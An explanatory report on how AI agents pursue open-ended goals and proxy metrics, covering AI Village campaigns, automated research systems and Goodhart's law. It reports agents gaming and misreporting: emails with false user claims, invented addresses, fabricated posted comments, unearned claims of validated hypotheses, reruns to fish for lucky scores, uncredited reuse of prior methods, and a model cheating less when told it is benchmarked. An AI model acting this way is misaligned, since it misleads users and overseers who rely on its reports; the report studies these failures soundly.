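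The agents began seeking players on the eighth day, after someone, presumably an organiser, advised them to stop waiting and work on making the game popular. They chose the method themselves, and over five days sent 120 to 150 emails to hospital wellness programmes, schools, games journalists and technology sites. Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, found that many of the emails contained false claims about who was already using the game.

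The agents found that none of their 60 emails to health organisations had bounced, but 6 of the 29 to technology and gaming contacts had. They paused to check their contacts and made an "Email Reliability Matrix" of the kinds of address that worked. However, the lack of a bounce shows only that an email reached a server, and a hospital's wellness office is an unlikely place to find people who play word games.

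The agents had one better reason to favour hospitals, a reported click-through rate of 29%, but that rate is based on very small numbers. The game had about 25 visitors, roughly half of them from emails, so the whole campaign brought in perhaps a dozen people. The delivery figures are also doubtful. Tekofsky estimates that the Claude agents, built on Anthropic's models, tried to send about 300 emails during this goal and the previous one. The agents had invented most of the addresses, and only a few dozen emails reached anybody.

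In the last few days the agents repaired the code that recorded where visitors came from. They didn't notice until the final day that the game's share button copied a player's result without a link to the game. They fixed it, and about 50 minutes later they recorded their first visit through a shared link. A working button would have made little difference with so few players, but it was the feature most closely connected to popularity, and the agents had worked on bounce rates and analytics first.

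### A Substack each

The next goal, announced on 17 November, was to start a blog on the newsletter platform Substack and "join the blogosphere". This time the organisers specified part of the goal themselves, according to AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025). They explained that joining the blogosphere meant responding to other bloggers and becoming part of a scene. They asked each agent to build its own audience and suggested that it think about topics and readers first.

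The agents picked their own niches. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about AI consciousness, GPT-5.1 about measurement, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about the failures of the platforms it was using. Seven agents had published a first post by the evening.

The organisers had asked for responses to other bloggers. Claude Haiku 4.5 led a campaign of comments on blogs about data and analytics, telling a story about a dashboard that had shown one visitor when there had really been 121. Logins, paywalls and closed comment sections hindered the campaign, but the agents reported reaching 50 "nodes" with a 100% success rate. These comments were easy to count, but they repeated the same anecdote on dozens of blogs and barely responded to any of them.

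Davis (2025) followed the run as a reader and reports in *The Best Lack All Conviction* that the agents did the first half of the goal, starting a Substack, much better than the second. By 27 November, o3 and GPT-5 had published nothing since the first day, and GPT-5.1 nothing since the third. The agents seemed to be spending most of their time on an automated pipeline for code left over from October's goal of reducing global poverty. When Davis asked why, someone in the project's Discord channel said that o3 had been pursuing its own project and had lured other agents into helping. AI Digest counts nine days of debugging and at least 17 failed runs in a row.

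This looks more like goal drift than bad specification. The agents understood the assignment well enough to start blogs, and the pipeline was clearly not a way to win readers. They were responding to a colleague's request for help, which probably seemed more urgent than an audience that would take weeks to build.

Claude Opus 4.5 joined on 25 November, eight days late, and still had the most popular blog, with 98 subscribers by Tekofsky's count. Davis thought it was more focused on the blogging goal than the others, since it kept answering readers' comments and messages. Davis supplied one subgoal as a reader, by asking in a comment whether a chatbot trained to follow instructions might be too gullible for long tasks and suggesting a post on the subject. Opus 4.5 wrote one the next day, and so did Opus 4.1, which mistakenly thought the comment was addressed to it.

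Perhaps answering readers wins subscribers, but Opus 4.5 may also have gained them for other reasons. Anthropic had released the model only the day before it joined the village, which must have drawn some attention. The agents' audience also often included people who already followed the village, so some subscribers may have been more interested in watching an AI write a blog than in what it wrote.

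An agent's audience can grow or shrink for reasons that have little to do with its work, and this can affect how well it does. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, reports that agents in the village raised about $2,000 in their 2025 charity fundraiser but only $510 in 2026, although the later agents were far more capable. The article's main explanation is that fewer people were following the village in 2026, and followers had been the main donors in 2025.

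### Ten videos in a day

On 18 May 2026 the organisers told each agent to run its own YouTube channel. In their message, reproduced in AI Digest's *Run your own Youtube channel!* (2026), they clearly asked for quality over quantity and allowed between one and ten videos per channel. The videos were for humans, but agents were not to promote them, because the organisers said good material should find its own viewers. Agents that ran out of things to do were to look for ways to improve their videos instead of waiting.

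In Brennan and Pettit's terms, the organisers had ruled out publicity and left the agents to compete by performing better. But the agents had to judge quality themselves, and the main number in the message they could check their progress against was the range of one to ten.

The organisers split the agents between two chat rooms. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, were in #best, and all the others were in #rest. By the end of the first day, at least three agents in #rest had published ten videos each. Claude Opus 4.5 made ten short philosophical pieces, two of them under 90 seconds long, and announced the tenth with the words "MAXIMUM GOAL ACHIEVED!" GPT-5.4 made ten explainers about debugging websites, and Claude Opus 4.6 made ten visual essays. The agents in #rest also shared video software settings and congratulated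 one another on their totals.

Each agent was allowed to publish at most ten videos, and Opus 4.5 treated that limit as the target. Within hours, the countable subgoal had replaced the vague one, even though the instructions explicitly warned against this. The agents may also have thought their videos were good and worked fast because they had a week to fill and orders not to wait. One agent later wrote that it had put reaching the maximum ahead of making excellent videos, and described the results as "illustrated blog posts". That fits the explanation that the count had replaced the original goal, but the agent wrote it after the organisers had criticised the videos, and language models are quick to agree with criticism. Cheering in the chat probably spread the habit too, so nobody can tell how many of the three agents would have done the same alone.

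The next day, the organisers told the agents that most of them had uploaded many low-quality videos, which was "the opposite of what this week's goal was about". They limited uploads to one a day and asked for subjects other than AI research.

More encouragingly, many of the agents then reviewed each other's videos. The organisers had imposed the slower pace, but nobody seems to have told the agents to do this. Opus 4.7 went through other agents' videos scene by scene. When Gemini 3.1 Pro published a video about how a language model produces a single token (a word or piece of a word), reviewers pointed out overlapping labels, silence at the end, and a missing caveat about random sampling. Elsewhere, agents spotted a line-break code showing as text on a closing slide.

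Some comments were about more than polish. Kimi K2.6 had made a video about an experiment in which it failed all ten attempts to recognise its own writing and showed no bias in favour of it. Opus 4.7 told Kimi that the argument became clear to a viewer at the slide explaining that the label on a text may not have caused a gap in observed scores.

Reviewing gave the agents a more useful proxy for quality than the number of uploads, because they could check whether they had fixed a fault, and fixing it usually made the video better. The proxy was still imperfect, since a video with no faults can be dull, and the reviewers were language models while the intended viewers were people. AI Digest gives a view count for only one video, Opus 4.5's *The Art of Noticing*, which hid a red balloon in the picture, gave viewers a 40-second exercise, and reached 76 views. No one had human viewers rate the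 videos from before and after the criticism, so the evidence that quality rose is the judgment in the summary and the faults that reviewers caught.

Not every agent slowed down. Gemini 3.5 Flash joined on the third day of the goal and published ten technical videos in about two days. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had forty-odd videos in its philosophy series by the end of the week, although some may have been older. If these numbers are right, both agents uploaded well over one video a day. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote the summary, nonetheless concluded that the agents had "genuinely internalized" the feedback.

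GPT-5.5, by contrast, withheld finished videos because it couldn't honestly claim to have checked the sound, or to have watched and listened all the way through. Accounts differ on how much it held back. According to the summary of the YouTube goal, it published nothing all week. According to AI Digest's *GPT-5.5*, a later profile also written by a model, it published five videos and withheld a sixth for days. Either way, GPT-5.5 took "quality" to include checks it couldn't complete, and it did not lower that standard. This may have spared viewers a bad soundtrack, but the videos couldn't attract an audience while they were unpublished.

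### Frameworks, trackers and scores

DeepSeek-V3.2 spent much of the five-day YouTube goal writing about how to make videos. It produced a 202-line production guide, a 219-line standards document and six templates that it said cut planning time by 48%. It also designed a 12-week mentorship programme.

DeepSeek-V3.2 had few alternatives. It works only with text and had no browser, so it could not upload the three videos it made. The scaffold also contributed by repeatedly nudging the agent for idling, and DeepSeek responded by writing reports about why it wasn't idle.

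But agents in the village were writing documents instead of doing the work long before that. During the first goal, the 2025 fundraiser, AI Digest noted that they tended to write coordination documents when they should have been raising money. That July, according to AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit*, they spent two weeks documenting a benchmark before someone told them to take it. By October, AI Digest records, the organisers were letting agents choose any goal that did not involve creating documents or spreadsheets.

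Kozobarich argues that this happens because an open-ended goal has no built-in measure of success, so agents make up their own signs that they are finished and often pick the wrong ones. In one example, agents planned a worldwide scavenger hunt. The hunt needed locations, the locations might need data attached, and the data might need a dashboard. Each addition made sense given the last, but within five minutes the agents had a project far too large to carry out.

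The village's rules may account for some of it. Agents now need the organisers' approval to contact strangers, and Binksmith says the organisers approve only messages of substantial value to the recipient. During the 2026 fundraiser, for Doctors Without Borders, the agents put more effort into proving that their donation links were genuine than into finding donors. Kozobarich points out that the rules made finding donors harder, though the agents treated proof as the main obstacle even where they could have done more. The rules cannot be the whole explanation, because agents wrote the coordination documents for the 2025 fundraiser when they were still free to contact people.

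On 6 July 2026 the organisers gave each of twenty-two agents a different goal to pursue for four months. DeepSeek-V3.2 had to build as many good relationships as it could with agents outside the village. It awarded itself points for them, once reporting a relationship quality of 84.25. When other agents warned it about scoring relationships, it apologised but kept counting. Its score fell from 98 to about 30 when Claude Opus 4.8 checked a set of comments DeepSeek claimed to have posted and found that none had appeared. According to AI Digest, DeepSeek then spent about a week declining to congratulate almost anyone, to protect a percentage it had devised itself. It later admitted that this did not fit the goal.

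GPT-5.5's goal in the same period was to attract daily active users, the number of people who use something on a given day. This time the organisers had chosen the metric. According to AI Digest's profile of GPT-5.5, it built a free one-minute logic puzzle, took it through more than 300 versions, and measured the traffic carefully. When its own test visits appeared in the figures, it said so and refused to count them as users. Reddit, Hacker News and the games site itch.io all blocked it, and it did not try to get around the blocks. Its requests for human playtesters went unanswered for weeks.

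GPT-5.5 did not fake the number it was trying to raise, but for four months it mostly reported fewer than ten users. It kept releasing small daily updates and recording the same statistics. At one point the organisers showed it that 57% of its actions had been pauses. It concluded that it had built a reliable puzzle system whose audience "stayed tiny and fragile".

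## What research agents do when asked for publishable work

Most of the people the AI Village agents tried to win over never turned up. A scientific conference is more dependable because it finds reviewers for the papers it considers. It also publishes the guidelines those reviewers follow, so an agent trying to get a paper accepted can work to known criteria. The agent can also ask a language model to score its drafts against those criteria before any human reads them.

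According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), AI systems now propose and test their own ideas in some projects at AI companies, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Experiments in automated research vary in who makes those judgements. Some designers write them into the system in advance, so the system always specifies what the model should improve next. Others give the agent a question and a budget and see what it does.

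### The AI Scientist

Sakana's AI Scientist, mentioned in the first section, turns a research topic into a finished paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a process with four phases, in which the designers decided what the system should try to improve in each phase.

The system starts by generating batches of ideas that vary on an archive of its earlier ones. In the version that builds on human-written code, the prompt casts the model as an "ambitious AI PhD student" who hopes to publish something significant. The model gives each idea a hypothesis, an experimental plan and scores from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. To check novelty, the system also searches a database of published papers for up to ten rounds and discards ideas that closely resemble existing work. This phase therefore favours ideas that the model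 finds interesting and that a literature search doesn't turn up, some of which will be missing from the literature because nobody thought them worth writing up.

In the more open-ended version, the system writes its own code and explores experiments as a branching tree. Each node is one experiment with its plan, code, results and plots. If the code crashes, or if a model that can read images finds the plots unclear, the system marks the node as buggy and may try to repair it later. GPT-4o chooses which of the working nodes to develop further, based on performance, how training went and plot quality.

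The search has four stages, each with a stopping rule. The system first gets a prototype to run, then tunes the prototype's settings until training is stable and the code has worked on at least two datasets. Next, it carries out the main research plan until the stage's computing budget runs out. The last stage has the same stopping rule and consists of ablations, experiments that remove parts of a method to see which ones matter. After each stage, a model picks the most promising node as the starting point for the next.

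This search optimises for working code with strong results and clear plots. Repeatedly picking the best result from many experiments will select some lucky ones. The designers therefore had the system repeat experiments with different random seeds and report the average and the spread.

The system writes the paper by filling in a blank conference template from its notes and plots. It does 20 rounds of searching for literature to cite, writing a justification for each citation, and a model checks that the figures match their captions. These steps are meant to produce a complete manuscript in the usual style of a machine-learning paper, and the system doesn't check at any of them whether the finding was worth reporting.

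That question goes to an automated reviewer. The model o4-mini reads the PDF, follows the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines and produces five separate reviews, which a model in the role of area chair combines into a decision. Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer on past ICLR submissions and measured its balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of accepted papers it accepts + share of rejected papers it rejects)

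The average of the two rates, 83% and 55%, was 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024. It was 66% on papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. Lu and colleagues compare these results with the agreement between the two human committees in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, which was also 66% on the same measure.

But the humans reached 66% with nearly the opposite errors. They rejected about half of the papers that the other committee accepted and let in only 17% of those it rejected. The automated reviewer rejected just 17% of the papers that ICLR accepted, but let in about half of those that ICLR rejected. Lu and colleagues say the comparison is rough because the papers came from different conferences. Still, a reviewer that lenient is a poor target for a system that writes papers, since it will often approve a draft that isn't ready. It also receives only the PDF, so it is unlikely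 to detect an invented result.

In the published system the review comes last, and the team used the scores to compare versions of the AI Scientist. Papers scored higher when the system used newer models or ran more experiments. The higher scores are good evidence that the papers became more convincing to o4-mini, but weaker evidence that the science improved.

### Three papers at a workshop

To get a human verdict, Lu and colleagues used an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which looks for interesting negative results. The conference leadership and the workshop organisers agreed to the test. The team gave the system the workshop's theme and writing prompts made for its format. People picked the most promising outputs at each stage and chose three finished papers that fitted the topic, had correct code and were properly formatted. Nobody edited the papers.

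The workshop reviewed 43 papers. Its reviewers knew that some came from an AI system but not which ones. One of the three AI-generated papers scored 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it above the average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The other two did not reach the threshold. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the successful paper, but the team withdrew it because they had decided beforehand to withdraw every AI-generated submission.

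The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Three papers that each had a 70% chance would produce at least one acceptance about 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³), so one acceptance in three is no better than ordinary submissions would get, even before allowing for noise in reviewers' scores. The team's own researchers read the three papers and judged one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

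People also supplied some of the judgement. Lu and colleagues argue that their filtering only saved money, because the system would have produced the same three papers anyway, along with others. The papers would have existed, but someone would still have had to decide which ones to submit.

The successful paper reported a negative result, which fit this workshop's preferences. The designers had picked the venue and written those preferences into the prompts, so the system never had to work out what its judges would like.

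### A pipeline with fewer rules

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tested how far models would get with much less structure. They set up six agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents generated ideas, turned them into hypotheses, planned experiments, evaluated the output, revised the plan and outlined the paper, passing files to one another in a shared folder. Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments and drafted the text. The system had no tree search, and the agent that evaluated the output also decided whether there was enough insight for a paper.

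The team took four ideas into this pipeline, after consulting the authors of the papers that had inspired them. Three of the four failed.

One reason was that the coding agent often replaced a difficult experiment with an easier one. In one project it had to combine a world model, which predicts how an environment will change, with a planner that searches through possible actions. Training had completed only 1% of its steps when it hit the computing platform's limits. The agent then decided to rewrite the training script around a simpler standard method, which it described as far more efficient and in line with cutting-edge research. It is easy to check whether an experiment runs, but the simpler experiment no longer tested the original idea.

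Agents also claimed success they hadn't achieved, declaring hypotheses validated when, for example, the only reward signal was a dummy or the baseline scored less than a tenth of its published result. Trehan and Chopra traced this to the evaluating agent, which relied on the coding agent's reports instead of examining the raw logs. They suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages this optimism, but they didn't test it.

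The fourth project tested whether semantic entropy could detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, and researchers had already used it to detect hallucinations. It detected jailbreaks poorly, and the paper explained why. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including this paper. Three AI reviewers gave it 4, 6 and 4, and a human reviewer gave it 4, on a scale where 6 is a strong accept.

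Before submission, though, people had edited the draft in two rounds with Claude Code, the second specifically to tone down overoptimistic claims. The model tended to call its work the "first ever". People had also noticed degenerate output in this project that the evaluating agent had missed. The accepted paper is therefore weak evidence of whether the pipeline would have produced an honest paper without them. Trehan and Chopra didn't count how often each failure occurred, and a count across four projects wouldn't have meant much.

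### Six days on an open question

Kirgis and colleagues, whose experiment opened this report, let their agents make more of the decisions. They gave each agent one of the two unpublished questions, six days and $3,000 of model credit.

One question was whether researchers could break a language model's persona, meaning its stable habits of tone and behaviour, into separate traits, then measure and control each one by changing the model's weights. The other concerned a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. These models give no warning when unfamiliar data make them less accurate. The agent had to design an alarm that worked without access to the correct answers and used some feature specific to this type of model. The researchers who wrote the questions took care not to hint at promising approaches.

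Both agents began with their most ambitious hypothesis. The graders later found these ideas reasonable and similar to what they had first tried themselves. The personas agent set aside about 42 hours to explore and planned to evaluate three methods. It tried one, saw some basic positive results and settled on it after five hours. It had hoped to report that a trained trait carries over to behaviour the model had not been trained on, but dropped that claim when an early test showed no such effect.

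The agent working on the alarm considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It mostly tested them on small or artificial datasets, which could easily miss a real effect. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if an agent starts with its boldest idea and rejects each one on weak evidence, it will end up with its least interesting one.

After failing to build an alarm that used the model's inner workings, the agent changed its goal and argued that no such alarm could exist. That paper was much easier to finish because the failed experiments now served as evidence. The personas agent also put its resources into a negative finding, repeating it on models of several sizes and from two families.

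Each agent could then get reviews from three outside AI reviewing tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. Neither agent's own reviewer ever recommended acceptance. The personas agent's paper scored 3 out of 10 in its first blind review. The agent ran the stronger experiments the reviewer demanded and accepted the result when one of them overturned the paper's main claim. The alarm agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, and every one ended in a "Weak Reject".

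After the early rounds, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats until they could describe the paper as honest. They didn't reconsider their choice of data or methods. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, said the agent's hypotheses became "narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

Agents are tempted to answer reviewers with caveats because a caveat takes seconds to write and meets the objection as stated, whereas a better experiment could take a day and might fail. But a paper made up mostly of caveats reports little, and their accumulation made these papers hard to read. The personas agent's reviewing subagent complained of a 40-line block that "argues with hypothetical reviewers", and Africa found that heavy hedging obscured what the agent had done.

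The scores may also have encouraged small repairs. "Weak Reject" suggests that a paper is close to acceptable, but the human graders thought these papers were far from it. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that harsher and better calibrated reviews might have led the agents to change direction. They can't tell how well the AI reviewers distinguish good papers from bad ones, because neither agent wrote a good one.

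### The lenient reviewer and the unspent budget

The AI reviewers disagreed. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the most lenient of the tools, recommended acceptance for early drafts. The others were far less positive, and one of their reviews said the draft read like "a converted internal document". Both agents gave the favourable verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. They didn't have to lie to do this, because they had several reviews and could emphasise the most favourable one, as many human authors do. Only one of the two agents used its single paid credit for refine.ink, the strongest reviewing tool available.

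Both agents also stopped early. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. In their completion reports, the agents admitted that the papers were still weak rejects and listed what they would do with more time, so Kirgis and colleagues extended the original five-day deadline by 24 hours. The personas agent spent nine hours of the extension testing a new method, which failed, and it recorded the failure. It used just over a third of its model budget in total. The alarm agent used about 40% and finished with two hours left.

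Kirgis and colleagues think the agents have a poor sense of what they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work much more slowly. In a much simpler setting, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) asked agents to learn a hidden judge's preferences by submitting attempts and studying the scores (*Inverse Rubric Optimization*). Agents did better when they could consult the judge more often, but by default they also didn't fully use the resources they had.

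A different scaffold produced the opposite problem. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, inside a loop that restarted the agent whenever it stopped with time and money left. This agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper when it began to scale one up. It found better data than the original agent, a real dataset that had shifted over time or between settings, but its paper had many of the same faults.

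### The grades

| | Personas paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Africa objected that the personas agent seemed to have picked its five traits by hand. He also doubted its main measure of success, because the agent trained a model on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait, which could make the control look better than it was. He did find it significant that training a model on the style of a misaligned model didn't make it behave in a misaligned way.

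Viet Nguyen, who graded the alarm paper, called the inference from a few failed signals to a general impossibility "a huge leap". He thought the alternative alarm the paper recommended was largely a copy of earlier work. But he praised the paper's honesty and said it listed its limitations thoroughly, sometimes too thoroughly.

These graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had spent months on their own answer to the same question, so they may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. But bias can't fully explain their criticism, because the agents' own reviewers had found many of the same faults. Two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents fail at this kind of work.

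### Who chose the subgoals

The designers gave the agents the subgoal of getting the draft past a reviewer. They told the agents that a NeurIPS rubric would decide their grade, and gave them reviewing tools with instructions to use them. They also set length limits and required 48 hours of exploration before any writing, unless a subagent judged that the exploration was sufficient. The agents decided for themselves which hypotheses to give up and how soon, whether to settle for a negative result, how to respond to criticism, which reviewer to believe and when to stop.

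The agents didn't reliably follow the subgoals they were given either. They acknowledged the exploration rules early on but later ignored them. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. An agent that wanted acceptance above all would surely have cut a page. The agents seem to have been aiming more for a paper in which every claim could survive an objection.

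### Was settling for a negative result a form of cheating?

Kirgis and colleagues searched the raw logs and code for reward hacking, which they defined as hiding or misrepresenting experiments or data to support a more compelling conclusion. They found no significant instances. The agents dropped their more marketable claims as contrary evidence emerged, and they supplied code to reproduce every result. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which was instructed to check their work, caught all five.

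The finding deserves weight because the team spent more than a hundred hours analysing logs rather than relying on the papers alone (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*). Most of the collaborators who made predictions beforehand had also expected worse, and 7 of 11 predicted that an agent would report its results selectively.

Some collaborators nevertheless argued that settling so early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking. The argument has some merit, because the agents had to hand in a paper and a series of quick failures is an easy way to fill one. The alarm agent's central claim also went well beyond its evidence, which is a fault in a negative result too.

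The team replies that, on its definition, reward hacking here would mean tricking the reviewer into giving a high score to a marketable but unsupported result. The alarm paper was unsupported but hardly marketable, and the agent openly described the paper's weaknesses. Nothing in the published account suggests that the agent chose the negative result because reviewers would like it. Kirgis and colleagues also admit that their design gave the agent no option to abstain, which may have pushed it towards a negative-results paper. With that option, it might have reported that it had tested six ideas too quickly to reach a conclusion. On this evidence, the retreat looks more like poor judgement by an agent that had to produce a paper than an attempt to win a high score, though the effect on the research was much the same.

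The agents may also have behaved well because they knew someone was grading them. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested this effect in an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative. If peralice is right that Fable 5.2 is the first model to react this way, the explanation probably doesn't apply to the older Opus 4.8 that Kirgis and colleagues used, but it would be a serious problem for anyone repeating their experiment with a newer model.

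### Inventing a training method

Agents behaved less scrupulously in a test that gave them a score to improve. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each and no internet access. The agents had to invent a technique that beat a strong existing baseline for post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Epoch AI then compared the improvement with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

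On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. The figure dropped to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for the method making training much slower and excluded improvements outside the task. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all. Similarly, when the company Prime Intellect had several models, including these two, try to improve a training procedure without internet access, none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

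When they stopped making progress, both of Epoch AI's agents reran nearly identical training runs and benefited from the random variation between them. If the scores of identical runs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the best of ten will be about 1.5*σ* above the average, even though the method hasn't changed. The transcripts show that both agents recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores but continued. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The AI Scientist also repeats its experiments, but to report the average and the spread.

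Both agents' write-ups were misleading. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of its metrics, and Sol didn't mention them. Both described their mechanisms at length, though these did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work that their reasoning showed they had drawn on. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, and that they can't tell how much of the behaviour was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. The transcripts make it hard to believe that confusion alone explains the behaviour, at least with the reruns.

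Kirgis and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol when they repeated the alarm experiment. It registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding when it could have invented a positive one. One run in each setting can't establish why the same model behaved so differently, and the scaffolds also differed. A plausible reason is that Epoch AI's agents had a noisy score that they could raise by themselves, while in the alarm experiment a reviewer kept pointing out flaws. If so, agents may be more likely to cut corners when trying to raise a score than when responding to a reviewer. A researcher could test this by giving the same agents the same problem with each kind of feedback.

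Newer models came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO. Its write-up didn't mention SDPO or say that the method came from existing work, even though it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several negative experiments, and presented a minor contributor to its score as its main novelty. Even when Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, the model couldn't match the published result.

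These scores will probably date quickly. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluation group METR that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure. Better scores don't necessarily bring more candid write-ups. Astra, which came closest to solving the task, left out where its method came from.

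## Campbell's law and the ways a proxy fails

When Epoch AI's agents reran the same training method in the hope of a lucky score, the score no longer indicated how good the method was. The reruns also used processor time that the agents could have spent looking for a better method. The psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, described both effects in the 1970s. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it tends to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

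Campbell counted these as two laws. One is that the indicator becomes less informative, and the other is that the activity changes for the worse.

### The number and the activity

One of Campbell's examples comes from research on American police departments, which officials and the public judged by their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could raise the rate by not recording a complaint until they had solved the case. This made the rate less informative, but police work could carry on much as before. Plea bargaining did more damage because it distorted justice as well as the statistics. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, probably including some he hadn't committed.

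An activity can also suffer even when the measure of it stays accurate. If Soviet planners set a nail factory's target by number, it made its smallest nails, and if they set it by weight, it made its largest. The factory could meet either target without falsifying a count, but the country ended up with too many of some goods and too few of others.

In an experiment in Texarkana, outside contractors taught struggling pupils and were paid according to how much the pupils' test scores improved. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test, and argued that better scores on that test were the agreed goal. Most people found this scandalous, but an agent could make the same defence if its task list includes "score at least 6 from an automated reviewer", as in the worked goal tree above. Campbell thought test scores were a good guide to achievement under ordinary teaching,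 but lost that value once they became the purpose of the teaching.

### Goodhart, Lucas and Strathern

Many people know the idea as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. In the early 1970s central banks began using the money supply to guide policy, and each tended to pick the measure of money whose relationship with national income had been most stable. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had picked. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted online, he calls this a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation.

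The remark covers only the first half of Campbell's law. It concerns the money supply no longer predicting inflation and does not address whether the target harms the economy.

The economist Robert Lucas made a more theoretical argument in 1976. A statistical relationship reflects decisions that people made under existing policies. A new policy gives them reasons to decide differently, so the old relationship can't predict what the new policy will do. Suppose that papers with long appendices have usually been more reliable, and a conference starts to reward long appendices. Authors, even honest ones, will then write them for a different reason, so the old data can't show how reliable the new papers will be.

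Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of Lucas's argument and adds that authorities who have set a target want to report success, so they may ignore manipulation they notice. A university that has promised to climb a ranking has the same reason not to investigate where its citations come from.

The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was building on work by Keith Hoskin. Her example is the upper-second-class degree. The more people expect every student to get one, the less it distinguishes between students. Strathern's version extends Goodhart's remark from economics to measurement in general and drops the words "tend to". Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with noticing the problem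 first and Goodhart with finding it independently.

### Four mechanisms

None of these statements explains in much detail how the result it describes comes about. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In the paper's set-up, a regulator cares about a goal *G* but can observe only a metric *M*, and keeps whatever scores above a threshold on *M*.

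A research agent is the regulator when it uses an automated reviewer to choose among its own drafts, and it may fool itself. When it submits a paper, the conference is the regulator and the agent is the one being regulated.

### Luck in the top score

The regressional variant needs nothing but noise. Suppose a paper's score is its merit plus an error,

*M* = *G* + *N*

where *G* and *N* are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A paper scores 2. Since merit and error have the same distribution, each contributes half of the score on average, so the paper's expected merit is 1. Nobody cheated, and the reviewers weren't biased. The general formula is

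expected merit = score × var(*G*) / (var(*G*) + var(*N*))

Assuming equal variances for merit and error is realistic for a single reviewer, because Cortes and Lawrence found that reviewers had only about half the variation in NeurIPS scores in common. Averaging three independent reviewers cuts the error variance to a third, so a paper with an average score of 2 has an expected merit of 1.5. This estimate is generous to the scores because it counts whatever reviewers agree on as merit.

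The gap widens when an agent writes many drafts and submits the one with the highest score. The table gives average results when the candidates are separate papers that differ in merit, and when they are rewordings of a single average paper, where only the error varies.

| Number of candidates | Separate papers: top score | Separate papers: merit of the winner | Rewordings: top score | Rewordings: merit of the winner |
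|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0 |

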